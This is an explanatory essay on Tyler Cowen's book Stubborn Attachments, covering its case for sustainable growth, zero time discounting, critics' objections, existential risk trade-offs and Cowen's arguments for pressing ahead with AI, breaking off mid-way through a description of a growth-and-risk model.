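# Tyler Cowen's Stubborn Attachments: the moral case for economic growth, and what it implies for AI

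## What does Stubborn Attachments argue?

*Stubborn Attachments: A Vision for a Society of Free, Prosperous, and Responsible Individuals* is a book of moral and political philosophy by the American economist Tyler Cowen, which Stripe Press published in October 2018. Cowen argues that a society should maximise sustainable economic growth, meaning growth that can continue without undermining the environment or the stability of civilisation, and that only absolute human rights should limit this goal. His case rests on the claim that the well-being of people who will live centuries from now matters as much as that of people alive today. Cowen also wants AI development to go ahead, though how far that view follows from the book is an open question.

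Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In 2018 he started Emergent Ventures, a fund that makes grants to people whose projects are too strange or small for the major foundations.

Cowen worked on the book for about 20 years, and two of his earlier papers set out parts of its reasoning at greater length. In his January 2019 summary for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debates, he described the book partly as a response to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the British philosopher Derek Parfit wondered whether judging acts by their consequences could give coherent advice to individuals or societies. Many economists also had doubts, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem and related results seemed to imply that they could say little about what is better for a society as a whole. Cowen thinks economists can make at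 least one such judgment with confidence.

### Why a much richer society is better

Pareto improvements, which make some people better off and nobody worse off, are rare, so anyone who recommends a policy has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. This difficulty is called the aggregation problem. Under cost-benefit analysis, a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Cowen points out in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007) that the winners hardly ever compensate the losers. In practice the test is a judgement that one group's gain counts for more than another group's loss, and many philosophers see no reason why total wealth should settle that.

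Cowen compares societies at such different levels of wealth that the choice of formula for weighing people's interests hardly matters. Denmark today is a better place to live, for virtually everyone, than Burkina Faso today or Denmark in 1930, and people's choices about where to migrate support this. If the much wealthier society is better, he argues, we have reason to endorse the choices that lead to it, which are those that raise the rate of sustainable growth. He concedes that some people lose along the way, but holds that one-time losses in the present cannot match gains that keep accumulating over generations.

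The same move lets him set aside doubts about whether people want what is good for them. A fast-food cheeseburger may not be worth $4.89 to its buyer once we count the harm to his health. It is much harder to doubt that the buyer gains from living in a society with anaesthetics, plentiful food and twenty extra years of life.

Cowen uses a broad measure of wealth that he calls Wealth Plus, defined in the book extracts on sive.rs' *Stubborn Attachments* page as the "total amount of value produced over a certain time period." It includes everything in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, plus leisure time, household production and environmental amenities. The broader measure changes the advice, because if everyone worked eighteen hours a day, GDP might rise but Wealth Plus would fall once we subtracted the lost leisure and the burnout.

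Survey research challenges the claim that wealth makes people better off, because growth above a moderate national income seems to add little to the happiness people report. Cowen responds partly by questioning what people mean by their answers. Kenyans report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do, and he infers that Kenyans have adjusted their language to what they can expect, not that they get better health care. If he is right, questionnaires understate well-being in rich countries. They also leave out people who died because a medicine did not yet exist. This second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing what respondents mean.

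### The Crusonia plant and compound growth

To show why growth should take priority over other good things, Cowen uses an example from the University of Chicago economist Frank Knight. Knight imagined a Crusonia plant, a crop that keeps growing by itself and yields more in every period. A plant that flowers beautifully but dies within a month is a worse choice, because the Crusonia plant's yield will eventually exceed anything the other could have offered. Cowen's maxim is "when in doubt, choose the Crusonia plant."

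Cowen thinks the nearest thing to a Crusonia plant in the real world is a modern, well-functioning economy. Most new ideas last, and good institutions build on them. Wealth pays for better government, which helps to produce more wealth. The effects can last a very long time. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen cites research suggesting that a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity today.

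Compounding supplies the numbers. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes and one grows two percentage points a year faster. After 55.5 years its income will be about three times the other's, because 1.02 multiplied by itself 55.5 times is roughly 3. Cowen treats a ratio of three to one as a fairly strict test of whether one outcome is plainly better than another, and gives the waiting times for several cases:

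| Extra growth per year | Years until income is three times as high | Years until income is five times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 110.4 | 161 |
| 2 percentage points | 55.5 | 81 |
| 5 percentage points | 22.5 | 33 |

If the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were that year. Hardly anyone would have noticed the difference in any single year. South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s, and compound growth accounts for the gap that has opened since.

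Extra growth can produce these figures within a few generations, rather than millions of years, but only if it lasts. A reform that raises income by 5 percent once, without changing the growth rate, makes people 5 percent richer in every later year, far short of a ratio of three to one. This is partly why Cowen specifies "sustainable" growth. His example of what to avoid is the Shah of Iran, whose forced modernisation produced high growth for a while and then a revolution, after which the economy often shrank. By Cowen's standard, the Shah did not maximise growth, and a more cautious policy would probably have produced more of it.

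### Counting future people equally

Compounding matters little to someone who gives the future little weight. A discount rate on well-being is the rate at which a benefit to people counts for less because it comes later, and even a modest rate has drastic effects over long periods. At 5 percent a year, the value of a benefit 500 years away is divided by 1.05^500, or about 39 billion. One life today would then count as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years' time, more than four times the present population of the Earth. At the same rate, one death 200 years from now would be as bad as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now, although both dates are remote to us. At 1 percent, the 500-year figure drops to about 145, but for any rate above zero there is some date beyond which one life today outweighs the survival of the human race.

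Cowen and Parfit argued for a discount rate of zero in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They reasoned that future costs and benefits will be no less real when they arrive. They asked readers to imagine turning twenty-one and learning that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert one evening. A positive discount rate would justify this trade, because discounting over two thousand years makes the death count for almost nothing compared with the dessert.

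In the 2007 article, Cowen examines the reasons economists usually give for discounting. One is impatience, such as preferring a steak dinner now to one next week. But impatience applies only to someone who has to wait. People who do not yet exist are not waiting, and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us. Another reason is risk, since a future benefit may never arrive. Cowen agrees that we should adjust for risk, but he wants us to do so directly, because risk does not rise in fixed proportion to distance in time. He also gives a thought experiment from physics, in which astronauts travel at nearly the speed of light and return millions of years from now, hardly aged. If later well-being counted for less, then the faster they traveled, the less reason we would have to give them fuel for a safe landing.

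None of this touches the discounting of money. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because its owner can invest it, whereas nobody can invest a unit of well-being and collect interest on it. Economists often write the discount rate on consumption as

ρ = δ + ηg

where δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Cowen's quarrel is with δ, which he would set at zero between generations. With growth of 2 percent and η equal to 1, a dollar next year would still count for 2 percent less than a dollar now, and a company appraising a factory can go on discounting its cash flows as before. On δ itself he has plenty of company among philosophers. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes broad agreement among them that it should be zero, though he goes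 on to question their reasons.

Cowen's argument for growth doesn't require a discount rate of exactly zero, only that distance in time never makes a catastrophe, or a vastly better future, insignificant. Under the overtaking criterion, one formal rule he considers, one path for society is better than another if it pulls ahead at some point and stays ahead for long enough, say fifty or two hundred years with no end in sight. A path with higher sustainable growth passes that test almost by definition. Cowen thinks he loses people when he moves from discounting to the arithmetic of compounding. He told Wiblin that philosophers readily accept a zero discount rate but resist the conclusion that growth may matter more than redistributing income.

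### If nobody can foresee the consequences

One serious objection to caring about the distant future is that nobody knows how our acts will affect it. A driver who stops at a yellow light instead of speeding through changes other drivers' journeys, which changes when later children are conceived and therefore who they are. A generation or two later, different people are marrying and leading countries. If Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down to pick one more daisy, Europe today would be very different. Philosophers call this uncertainty the epistemic problem, and some take it as a reason to reject consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts primarily or solely by their consequences.

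In his 2006 paper *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen replies by asking how large the known stakes are. His example is a terrorist about to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping him will change who is born in the future and might bring about another Hitler, but so might failing to stop him. These effects make the future harder to predict either way and favour neither choice, so the millions of lives at stake still count in favour of stopping him.

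Cowen argues that large stakes can decide a choice whose wider consequences are unknown, but small ones may not. The philosopher James Lenman, whose work Cowen is answering, imagines the planners of the D-Day landings choosing between two beaches. They have no military reason to prefer either, and they know only that a landing on one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman finds it absurd that the dog should decide the question when the choice has so many other consequences that the planners can't foresee. Cowen grants that the intuition has some force, because our comparisons of large and complex things are rough, and a small improvement to one need not change the result. A newly discovered two-minute piano piece would not make Beethoven a greater composer than Mozart, but fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth would. Cowen then replaces the dog with a hundred innocent civilians, and in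 that case the planners clearly should choose the other beach. He concludes that only big and important goals "stand above the ever-present froth" of uncertainty.

He also argues that total ignorance about the major consequences is a special case. If the planners knew only that one beach would be better in the unlikely event of a windstorm, they should choose that beach. A slight idea about something important is enough to act on, and we have at least that much in most real decisions.

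Cowen considers sustained growth over generations the clearest example of a goal large enough to survive the objection. The same reasoning makes him modest about how to achieve it. If someone's preferred policy has a 2 percent chance of being the right one and each rival has 1 percent, that person should back it but still expect to be wrong. Cowen therefore wants people to commit firmly to the goal, hold their views on how to reach it loosely, and tolerate those who favour other means.

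### Rights, plural values and practical advice

Cowen puts one limit on the pursuit of growth, which is that it must not violate what he calls absolute or inviolable human rights. He thinks some acts are wrong even if they would raise long-run growth, and he gave Wiblin the example of torturing and slaughtering innocent babies. He asserts this limit more than he argues for it, relying on intuition, and in Cato Unbound he calls the concept "a kind of placeholder" whose scope he has not tried to set out. For the most part he thinks these rights match the libertarian ban on aggression, but he leaves open whether people might also have a right to be helped when others could save them, and he does not object to modest taxation in a democracy. Because he gives no full list of rights, readers cannot tell exactly which growth policies the limit forbids.

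Cowen's case for growth relies heavily on his pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves, including happiness, beauty, justice and discovery. He concedes that a utilitarian, who counts only well-being, has fairly modest grounds for wanting more wealth once people are comfortable. A pluralist has much stronger grounds, because a richer society also gives people more art, more travel, kinder workplaces and more freedom to leave the place and class they were born into. Pluralism also rules out some very happy futures. When Wiblin asked about a perfectly safe and blissful drug, Cowen replied that a life devoted to it might be no better than an ordinary one, and that he did not want the whole world "to become lotus eaters".

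Cowen argues that nobody can plan a specific benefit for people eighty years from now, but good institutions and norms are likely to help in a wide range of futures, so a society should invest in them "obsessively". He thinks individuals should work hard, save, build things and look after their families. Although his premises are unusual, this advice is close to common-sense morality, which he counts in the theory's favour. He contrasts it with the heavy personal sacrifice that the philosopher Peter Singer asks of people in rich countries. Parts of East Asia have pursued growth as a goal and succeeded, whereas Cowen knows of no society that has run on Singer's principles.

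Cowen gives government a substantial role, including protecting the environment and supplying other public goods. He judges redistribution by the same standard as everything else. According to the passage collected at sive.rs, a society should redistribute "only up to the point that it maximizes the rate of sustainable economic growth." This standard supports programmes against malnutrition, because healthy children grow into productive adults, but it rules out transfers that leave poor people with little reason to earn more and taxes that stifle private enterprise. Cowen expects growth to do more for the poor in the long run than such transfers would.

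### Stability and existential risk

Wiblin picked out one passage as the best short summary of the book, and Cowen accepted it as a summary. In it, Cowen asks how to boost growth, how to make civilisation more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. He has reason to worry about stability, since the sixty civilisations in a database he cites lasted 402.6 years on average, and those since the fall of Rome only 304.5. He writes that progress and stability call for a "tightrope act", and that the end of the world would be terrible however far off it came. But he expects the two aims to support each other most of the time, since a society that stays poor cannot defend itself against invaders or survive a drought.

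Even so, most of the book is about growth. Earlier drafts contained much more on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation's prospects, but Cowen spent years cutting that material. He told Wiblin that he had not repudiated any of those ideas. Other writers had already covered them, beginning with the American judge Richard Posner in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Cowen thought growth was the neglected subject.

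The omitted material still bears on the argument, because the whole argument depends on how long civilisation will last. Cowen accepts in Conversations with Tyler that maximising growth would no longer be the right guide if the end were likely to come soon. His central guess is a world of about 10 billion people that lasts for centuries but not for 50,000 years. That is long enough for growth to compound substantially, but far short of the millions of years that would make a lower risk of extinction matter more than faster growth.

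## What do philosophers, economists and effective altruists object to?

Cowen's critics in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, focus most on his guess about how long civilisation will last. They share his concern for future people but would put more effort into making sure those people exist. Philosophers and economists have mostly questioned other steps in his argument, such as whether it requires anyone to live differently and whether even more wealth would do much for our descendants.

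### Radical premises, ordinary advice

Cowen's lead essay for Cato Unbound, *The Case for the Longer Term*, drew responses from three writers. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought Cowen reversed the usual order of a philosophical argument, which starts from something plausible and ends somewhere surprising. He starts by giving people a thousand years from now the same weight as people today, but his advice, which she sums up as "as you were!", is close to common-sense morality.

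She suspects that the book is an answer to Peter Singer, who argues that if we would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, we should not ignore children dying far away. When she put Singer's argument to her nine-year-old son, he gave his life savings of about $50 to Oxfam and was appalled that she would not do the same. On her reading, Cowen escapes Singer's demand by extending impartiality from distant people to future people, so that money that keeps the economy growing does more good than money given away. And since nobody can foresee what future people will need, the safest course is to keep things roughly as they are.

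Cowen replied that nothing suggests the status quo already maximises growth. He would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, which neither major American party supports. He argues that the cost of "replacing" a life should have some bearing on what we spend to save it, just as nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild. Callard objected that one person can't replace another the way one house can. Cowen countered that if we can't compare lives at all, we can't rank societies or make policy. Callard thinks a government can instead ask how much care it owes each person, just as she decided to read her students' outlines but not their drafts without comparing the worth of their minds. Her approach offers a way to set a health budget, but it doesn't help with Cowen's larger question of which society is better.

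Callard's charge fits private life better than public policy. Eli Dourado, another respondent, listed what maximising growth would require of the United States, including far more housing in productive cities, many more immigrants, looser safety rules for new technologies and much more basic research. Cowen has little patience for open borders, but the economist Bryan Caplan, on the economics website Econlib, thinks Cowen's principle of growth limited by rights should make him far more sympathetic to them. Policies like these would change a rich country a great deal, even if its citizens went on living much as before.

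### Richer descendants and today's poor

Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, accepted the arithmetic of compounding but questioned whether it should decide policy. He calculated that even with growth below 2 percent, American GDP per person would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. He asked why, if our grandchildren will be that much richer anyway, we shouldn't spend more now on community colleges or raise the minimum wage to $15. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the two aims conflict less than Kim supposed. For other policies he pointed to his blog, and he never calculated, as Kim wanted, how much a dollar spent on a community college would cost later generations.

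Kim's question is still a good one even if the discount rate on well-being is zero. We can give equal weight to the well-being of a poor person today and a rich person in 2218 and still think that a dollar does more for the poor one. Scott Sumner, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib in November 2018, complains that Cowen sometimes treats valuing future well-being equally as if it meant valuing future consumption equally. Sumner wishes he had saved less when he was young, because an extra $100 then would have been worth more to him than $2,000 now.

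Sumner also doubts that wealth makes people much happier once they have the basics, because they get used to each improvement. When he was twelve, dentists still filled cavities without painkillers, and he finds that the more pain he removes from his life, the more the small pains bother him. He would not be surprised if each doubling of income raised well-being by only 1 or 2 percent. On those figures, Cowen's threefold gap in income, which is about 1.6 doublings, would raise well-being by roughly 2 or 3 percent. Cowen, as a pluralist, can reply that he values more than happiness. Sumner still favours growth, because he thinks even a 20 percent chance that wealth makes us happier is worth pursuing.

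Sumner raises a more serious objection in the same review. He guesses that about 99 percent of pro-growth reforms raise the level of GDP without changing its long-run growth rate. Reform might raise North Korea's output from 10 percent of what current science and technology make possible to 60 percent, as in South Korea, but the extra growth would then stop. Raising the limit takes breakthroughs in basic science, which are hard to achieve. If Sumner is right, very few policies can produce the lasting increases in the growth rate that Cowen's argument from compounding requires.

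Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, questions the premise that we should care about the distant future at all. In a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that most people act as if they care little about it, and that such preferences, including moral ones, can be consistent. In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, he defends economists' habit of judging outcomes by what people want. Cowen objects that justice and beauty matter too. Hanson replies that anyone who consistently chooses justice reveals a preference for it, and that because people disagree about morality, they need economists' tools to find bargains that suit everyone. But future people cannot bargain with us, so a deal among the living may ignore them. Cowen responds to such indifference by asking us to imagine that our ancestors a thousand years ago had accepted slightly lower growth because they didn't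 care about us, and had left us in extreme poverty. The example shows how indifference can harm later generations, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't care about them.

### Two weaknesses that Cowen concedes

Cowen thinks the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress doesn't last. If societies tend to fall back after they advance, extra growth today has no lasting benefit, and debating how to get it is pointless. He replies with an argument from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Even if decline had a 37 percent chance and progress 63 percent, he argues, the gains from progress would dominate the average.

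Cowen also concedes that he has described the benefits of growth only for humans. Growth takes land from wild animals, and modern economies have brought factory farming. In his defence, he says that no other philosopher has found a workable way to weigh animal well-being against human well-being. This reply is weak by his own standards, because he argued against Lenman that very large stakes can decide a choice even when our comparisons are rough. The suffering on factory farms could well be that large.

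### Faster growth or a safer future?

Rob Wiblin was then research director of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers in which they can do the most good. He agreed with most of Cowen's premises. In a conversation with Cowen, he asked him to picture a graph of well-being over time. Cowen wants the line to climb faster, and Wiblin asked why he didn't concentrate instead on making sure that it never drops to zero.

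Cowen answered that "sustainable" already covers this, and that a stagnant United States would have less to spend on science that might stop an asteroid. Wiblin thought this was an argument for enough growth to keep people hopeful, and that raising growth from 4 percent to 8 percent might not make anyone safer. Cowen replied that the country was growing at only 2.7 percent during a strong recovery, nowhere near a dangerous speed. That is a fair answer to the worry about growing too fast, but it does not show that someone who wants a safer world should work on growth.

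Wiblin then turned to neglectedness, the idea that a person does more good where few others are working. Millions of people already try to make the economy grow because it earns them money, whereas few work on preventing a war between the United States and China. He would almost always send a talented person to the second problem. Cowen called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and said he would gladly fund good ideas for reducing the danger, but he didn't know what most people could do about it. Nearly everyone can do something for growth and measure whether they are succeeding. This is a good reason for a whole society to adopt growth as its goal, but a weaker reason for an individual to do so if they have a useful idea about nuclear risk. Cowen applies Wiblin's test himself at Emergent Ventures, where he chooses grants partly by asking whether anyone else would fund them.

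Wiblin also worried that technology is advancing faster than wisdom, and cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's line that humanity has Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. Cowen thought the reverse was true. China and India have grown mainly by running companies better and using existing techniques, and he guessed that new technology accounted for only about one percentage point of world growth, which was above 4 percent. But better-run companies are not evidence that governments have become wiser about weapons. Sumner's review makes the problem harder for Cowen, because if lasting growth depends on new science, the growth he most wants is also the kind most likely to produce new weapons.

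Their test case was the Soviet Union, which grew very fast under Stalin and then built a nuclear bomb. Cowen regards that growth as "obviously a huge plus", because the Soviets stopped the Nazis and because ordinary people, including his own father-in-law, lived better and longer. Wiblin agreed that it looked good in hindsight, but said a reasonable person in 1949 might have wished the country poorer, since nobody knew whether a nuclear standoff would be stable. Cowen answered that the only two nuclear attacks in history happened when a single country had the bomb. He also conceded that the post-war theorists who expected another nuclear war may have been right, and that the world may have been lucky. If it was luck, the Soviet case is weak evidence about whether growth and stability go together.

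### What a year of progress is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument for safety over speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that the galaxies nearest to us could support so many people that each second's delay in settling them means losing more than a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concludes that safety should matter far more than speed to a utilitarian. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He grants that speed matters much more if only people already alive count, because they may die before the benefits arrive.

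Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asks in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) what we gain by bringing all progress forward by a year. Suppose civilisation would normally pass through stages 1 to T, one a year, and that v(n) is the value of a year spent at stage n. If we skip ahead by one stage and the end still comes on the same date, we live through stages 2 to T + 1, and the gain is

v(T + 1) − v(1)

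In Toby Ord's model, if the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year gives us one more year at the highest level we reach and one less at today's level. But if progress itself brings the end, for instance through the discovery of a weapon that destroys civilisation, the end comes a year sooner, and we lose a year at today's level without gaining one later. Ord thinks we know too little about which case we are in to say that faster progress is good overall. He suggests trying to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others.

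The value of faster growth relative to lower extinction risk depends on the time horizon. Suppose humanity lasts until a fixed date unless it goes extinct early, and well-being stops rising once income reaches 100 times today's level. Suppose too that every year after that point is equally valuable and the years before it count for little by comparison. Reaching that income one year earlier then gains about one year's worth of value. Cutting the risk of an early extinction by one percentage point saves 1 percent of the whole future, which is 10 years' worth if the horizon is 1,000 years and 100 if it is 10,000.

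A lasting rise in the growth rate is much more valuable than a one-time gain of a year, because the lead keeps widening. Income takes about 233 years to reach 100 times today's level at 2 percent growth, but about 156 years at 3 percent, which is 77 years sooner.

| Change | Years' worth gained, 1,000-year horizon | Years' worth gained, 10,000-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving one year earlier | 1 | 1 |
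| Raising income once by 5 percent | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Growing at 3 percent instead of 2 | up to 77 | up to 77 |
| Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point | 10 | 100 |

The growth figure depends heavily on the assumption that well-being has a ceiling. If well-being rose in proportion to income for ever, the extra percentage point of growth would make people about 17,000 times better off after 1,000 years, and would easily be worth more than a one-point cut in extinction risk. But Cowen told Wiblin that technology might make human life twice as good and quite a bit longer, not a hundred times better. If life improves steadily until it is twice as good as now, the gain from faster growth shrinks from 77 years' worth to about 19, because the years before the ceiling are already worth at least half as much as those after it. Growth is still worth more than the cut in risk over 1,000 years,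 but far less over 10,000. These figures don't account for cost, and nobody knows whether an extra point of growth for a century and a half would be easier to achieve than the cut in risk.

### Cowen's short horizon

Cowen's first reply is that we seldom have to choose between growth and safety. When Dourado asked how much growth he would give up for safety, Cowen answered that good institutions are the best way to get both. He admitted that the two will sometimes conflict and that he doesn't say in the book what to do then. He also said he puts special weight on avoiding extinction. He would refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the galaxy and a 49 percent chance of losing it, although its expected value is positive. This brings him closer to Wiblin than his book's emphasis suggests.

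He also doubts that a society could give up growth even if it wanted to. Suppose we knew that the world would survive only if everyone lived like Tolkien's hobbits. Cowen thinks creating such a society would take brutal totalitarian rule and might hasten a nuclear war, so we do better to improve warning systems and make existing weapons safer. That is a strong case against trying to stop growth, but Wiblin had asked only for some effort to move from growth to safety.

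Cowen resists Bostrom's conclusion mainly because he expects civilisation to end long before anyone settles other galaxies. Small risks add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 37 percent over 1,000 years and roughly 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. Cowen put the chance that two countries would exchange nuclear weapons within 30 years at about 5 percent, which works out to more than 0.1 percent a year, though he wasn't sure that one exchange would bring down civilisation. He expects the risk of extinction to rise over the coming century, as destructive weapons become cheaper and easier to carry.

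A short horizon weakens the case for safety. With a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation can expect to last another 1,000 years on average. Removing all risk for one year would therefore save 0.1 percent of 1,000 years, or one year, which is no more than we would gain if progress arrived a year earlier. The result is the same at any constant rate, because a higher risk shortens the expected future in proportion. But this calculation compares a temporary cut in risk with progress that lasts. Permanently halving the yearly risk would double the expected future to 2,000 years, a far bigger gain than any growth policy in the table would bring. Cowen can fairly reply that nobody knows how to halve the risk permanently.

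Much therefore depends on whether the risk will stay high. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. If so, even a temporary reduction in risk now could protect a very long future. Cowen expects the danger to persist because he thinks war will keep recurring. Neither has much evidence, because nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century. Economists have since built formal models to study whether growth itself raises or lowers the total risk.

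The short horizon can also undercut Cowen's own argument. An extra percentage point of growth takes about 110 years to triple income. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, civilisation has a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, so the case for growth is barely weakened. At 1 percent a year, the chance is only 33 percent, and most of the promised gains would probably never be realised. Too long a horizon also weakens his argument. He told Wiblin that growth would still matter enormously if the world ended in 10,000 years. That is true, but on the assumptions in the table, a one-point cut in extinction risk would matter more. Growth takes priority only if civilisation lasts long enough for compounding to work, but no longer than a few thousand years.

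Cowen cannot be sure that the horizon falls in that range. A 1 percent chance that humanity lasts 10 million years would add 100,000 years to the expected future, enough to make safety the priority again. He resists letting such remote possibilities decide what we do. In the interview he compared such reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. He raised the comparison as an objection to his own book, because growth might also have only a 1 percent chance of continuing into the far future. He did not say how small a chance must be before we may ignore it.

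## Why does Cowen want AI development to go ahead, and does his book support that?

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI depends mainly on how he expects governments to behave, and only partly on the growth AI might bring. He made the political argument in December 2022, in a talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews. He could see an argument for stopping AI if someone could stop it everywhere, but he thinks nobody can, because the United Nations is powerless and China is developing the technology too. So he thinks the real question is which country comes first, and he wants the United States to press ahead at full speed so that it wins.

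### Rivalry with China and the end of a quiet era

Little of this comes from *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen admitted in the talk that he favours an American victory partly because he takes a side, though he also thinks it would be better for the world. Equal concern for future people is no reason to prefer one country over another. The case for growth doesn't clearly favour America either, because China's economy has grown much faster for most of the past forty years. The book's commitment to absolute human rights would give him a better reason to prefer the United States, but he did not make that argument at St Andrews.

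Wanting to win is also a poor reason for going as fast as possible, because a country with a long lead can slow down and still finish first. Cowen's conclusion holds only if the American lead over China is too short for that, which is a factual claim.

In an essay first published on Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2023) also argued that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology arrived. AI is now ending the technological calm, while Ukraine and Taiwan are straining American dominance. Since the quiet era is ending anyway, Cowen thinks we should ask whether we will get anything in return for the upheaval. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler,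 and he would still take it "in a heartbeat".

Cowen expected AI to prolong American dominance a little. He saw no reason to wait until China had its own version of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He ruled out international cooperation because governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

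Part of this reasoning is circular. AI is the radical change that ends the technological calm, so the end of the calm is a reason to build AI only if someone else will build it anyway, which brings the argument back to China. The strain on American power is a better reason, because it would exist without AI. If that strain makes a great war more likely, a technology that lowers the danger is worth having. Cowen says that AI can help with other existential risks, but he doesn't explain how.

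Cowen has been warier of other technologies. In 2018 he told Wiblin that genetic engineering might be a bigger event than nuclear weapons, and that it gave more reason to worry than to cheer. Yet countries could race to develop it too, and it might also make people richer. Evidently his commitment to growth does not oblige him to welcome every powerful invention. He has to judge how dangerous each one is, and he thinks nobody can foresee AI's effects.

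### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen expects much less growth from AI than many of the people building it. In a speech in New York in May 2026, he predicted that AI would raise American growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, 2026). Government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy, and he expects them to adapt very slowly. A video description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) calls such obstacles "human bottlenecks". Cowen still thinks the extra half point matters a great deal, because it would bring the national debt of $39 trillion under control. If he is right, AI would make growth more sustainable as well as faster.

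After a century, income would be 11.8 times today's level at 2.5 percent growth and 7.2 times at 2 percent, a difference of about 63 percent. That is a large gain, but it is well short of the threefold difference in Cowen's test, which would take more than two centuries to reach with an extra half point of growth.

Other forecasts are much higher. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30 percent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They point out that 4.7 percent growth would double income in 15 years, which would already be extraordinary.

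| Growth per year | Income after 15 years, compared with 2 percent growth | Years until income is three times as high as with 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent (Cowen) | 8 percent higher | 225 |
| 4.5 percent (middle of Moll and Imas's range) | 44 percent higher | 45 |
| 10 percent (low end of Amodei's range) | 3.1 times as high | 15 |
| 30 percent (Aschenbrenner) | 38 times as high | 5 |

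Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast, but think double-digit economic growth would require too many things to happen at once. AI would have to automate work across the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending on what it automates instead of on things that still need human labor or scarce materials. Firms would need customers for all the extra output. AI-driven cyber incidents would have to leave most of the gain intact, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively. They have bet that American economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

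Cowen's argument about bottlenecks resembles a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of a paper on AI and the economic future, Jones (2026) treats production as a chain limited by its weakest link. In a simple version, if machines could do a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities, total output would rise only by a factor of 1/(1 − s). With half the economy stuck, as Cowen supposes, output would at most double. But a doubling over fifty years would add 1.4 percentage points a year. Slow hospitals and universities therefore cannot fully explain Cowen's low figure, so he must also expect small or late gains in the rest of the economy.

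Such a doubling would be a one-time gain, which is what Sumner thinks most reforms produce. AI could do more for the long-run growth rate if it took over scientific research. Jones, who went on leave to work for Anthropic after finishing the paper, thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automated nearly every task. Past growth is a reason for caution. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and electricity, computers and the internet did not lastingly raise that rate, though growth would probably have slowed without them.

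### Whether faster progress is safer

Extra growth meets Cowen's standard only if it is sustainable, so much depends on whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The Oxford economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They begin with a world where the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. At twice the speed, it lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 4.9 percent. Stopping partway through the stage would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would then continue for ever.

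This strengthens Cowen's case against standing still, because a world that already has nuclear weapons remains at risk even if it stops inventing things. But faster development only helps if a safer stage lies ahead. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in this model at any speed.

To explain why later stages might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. Consumption and yearly risk are

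C = Ax

δ = kA^α x^β

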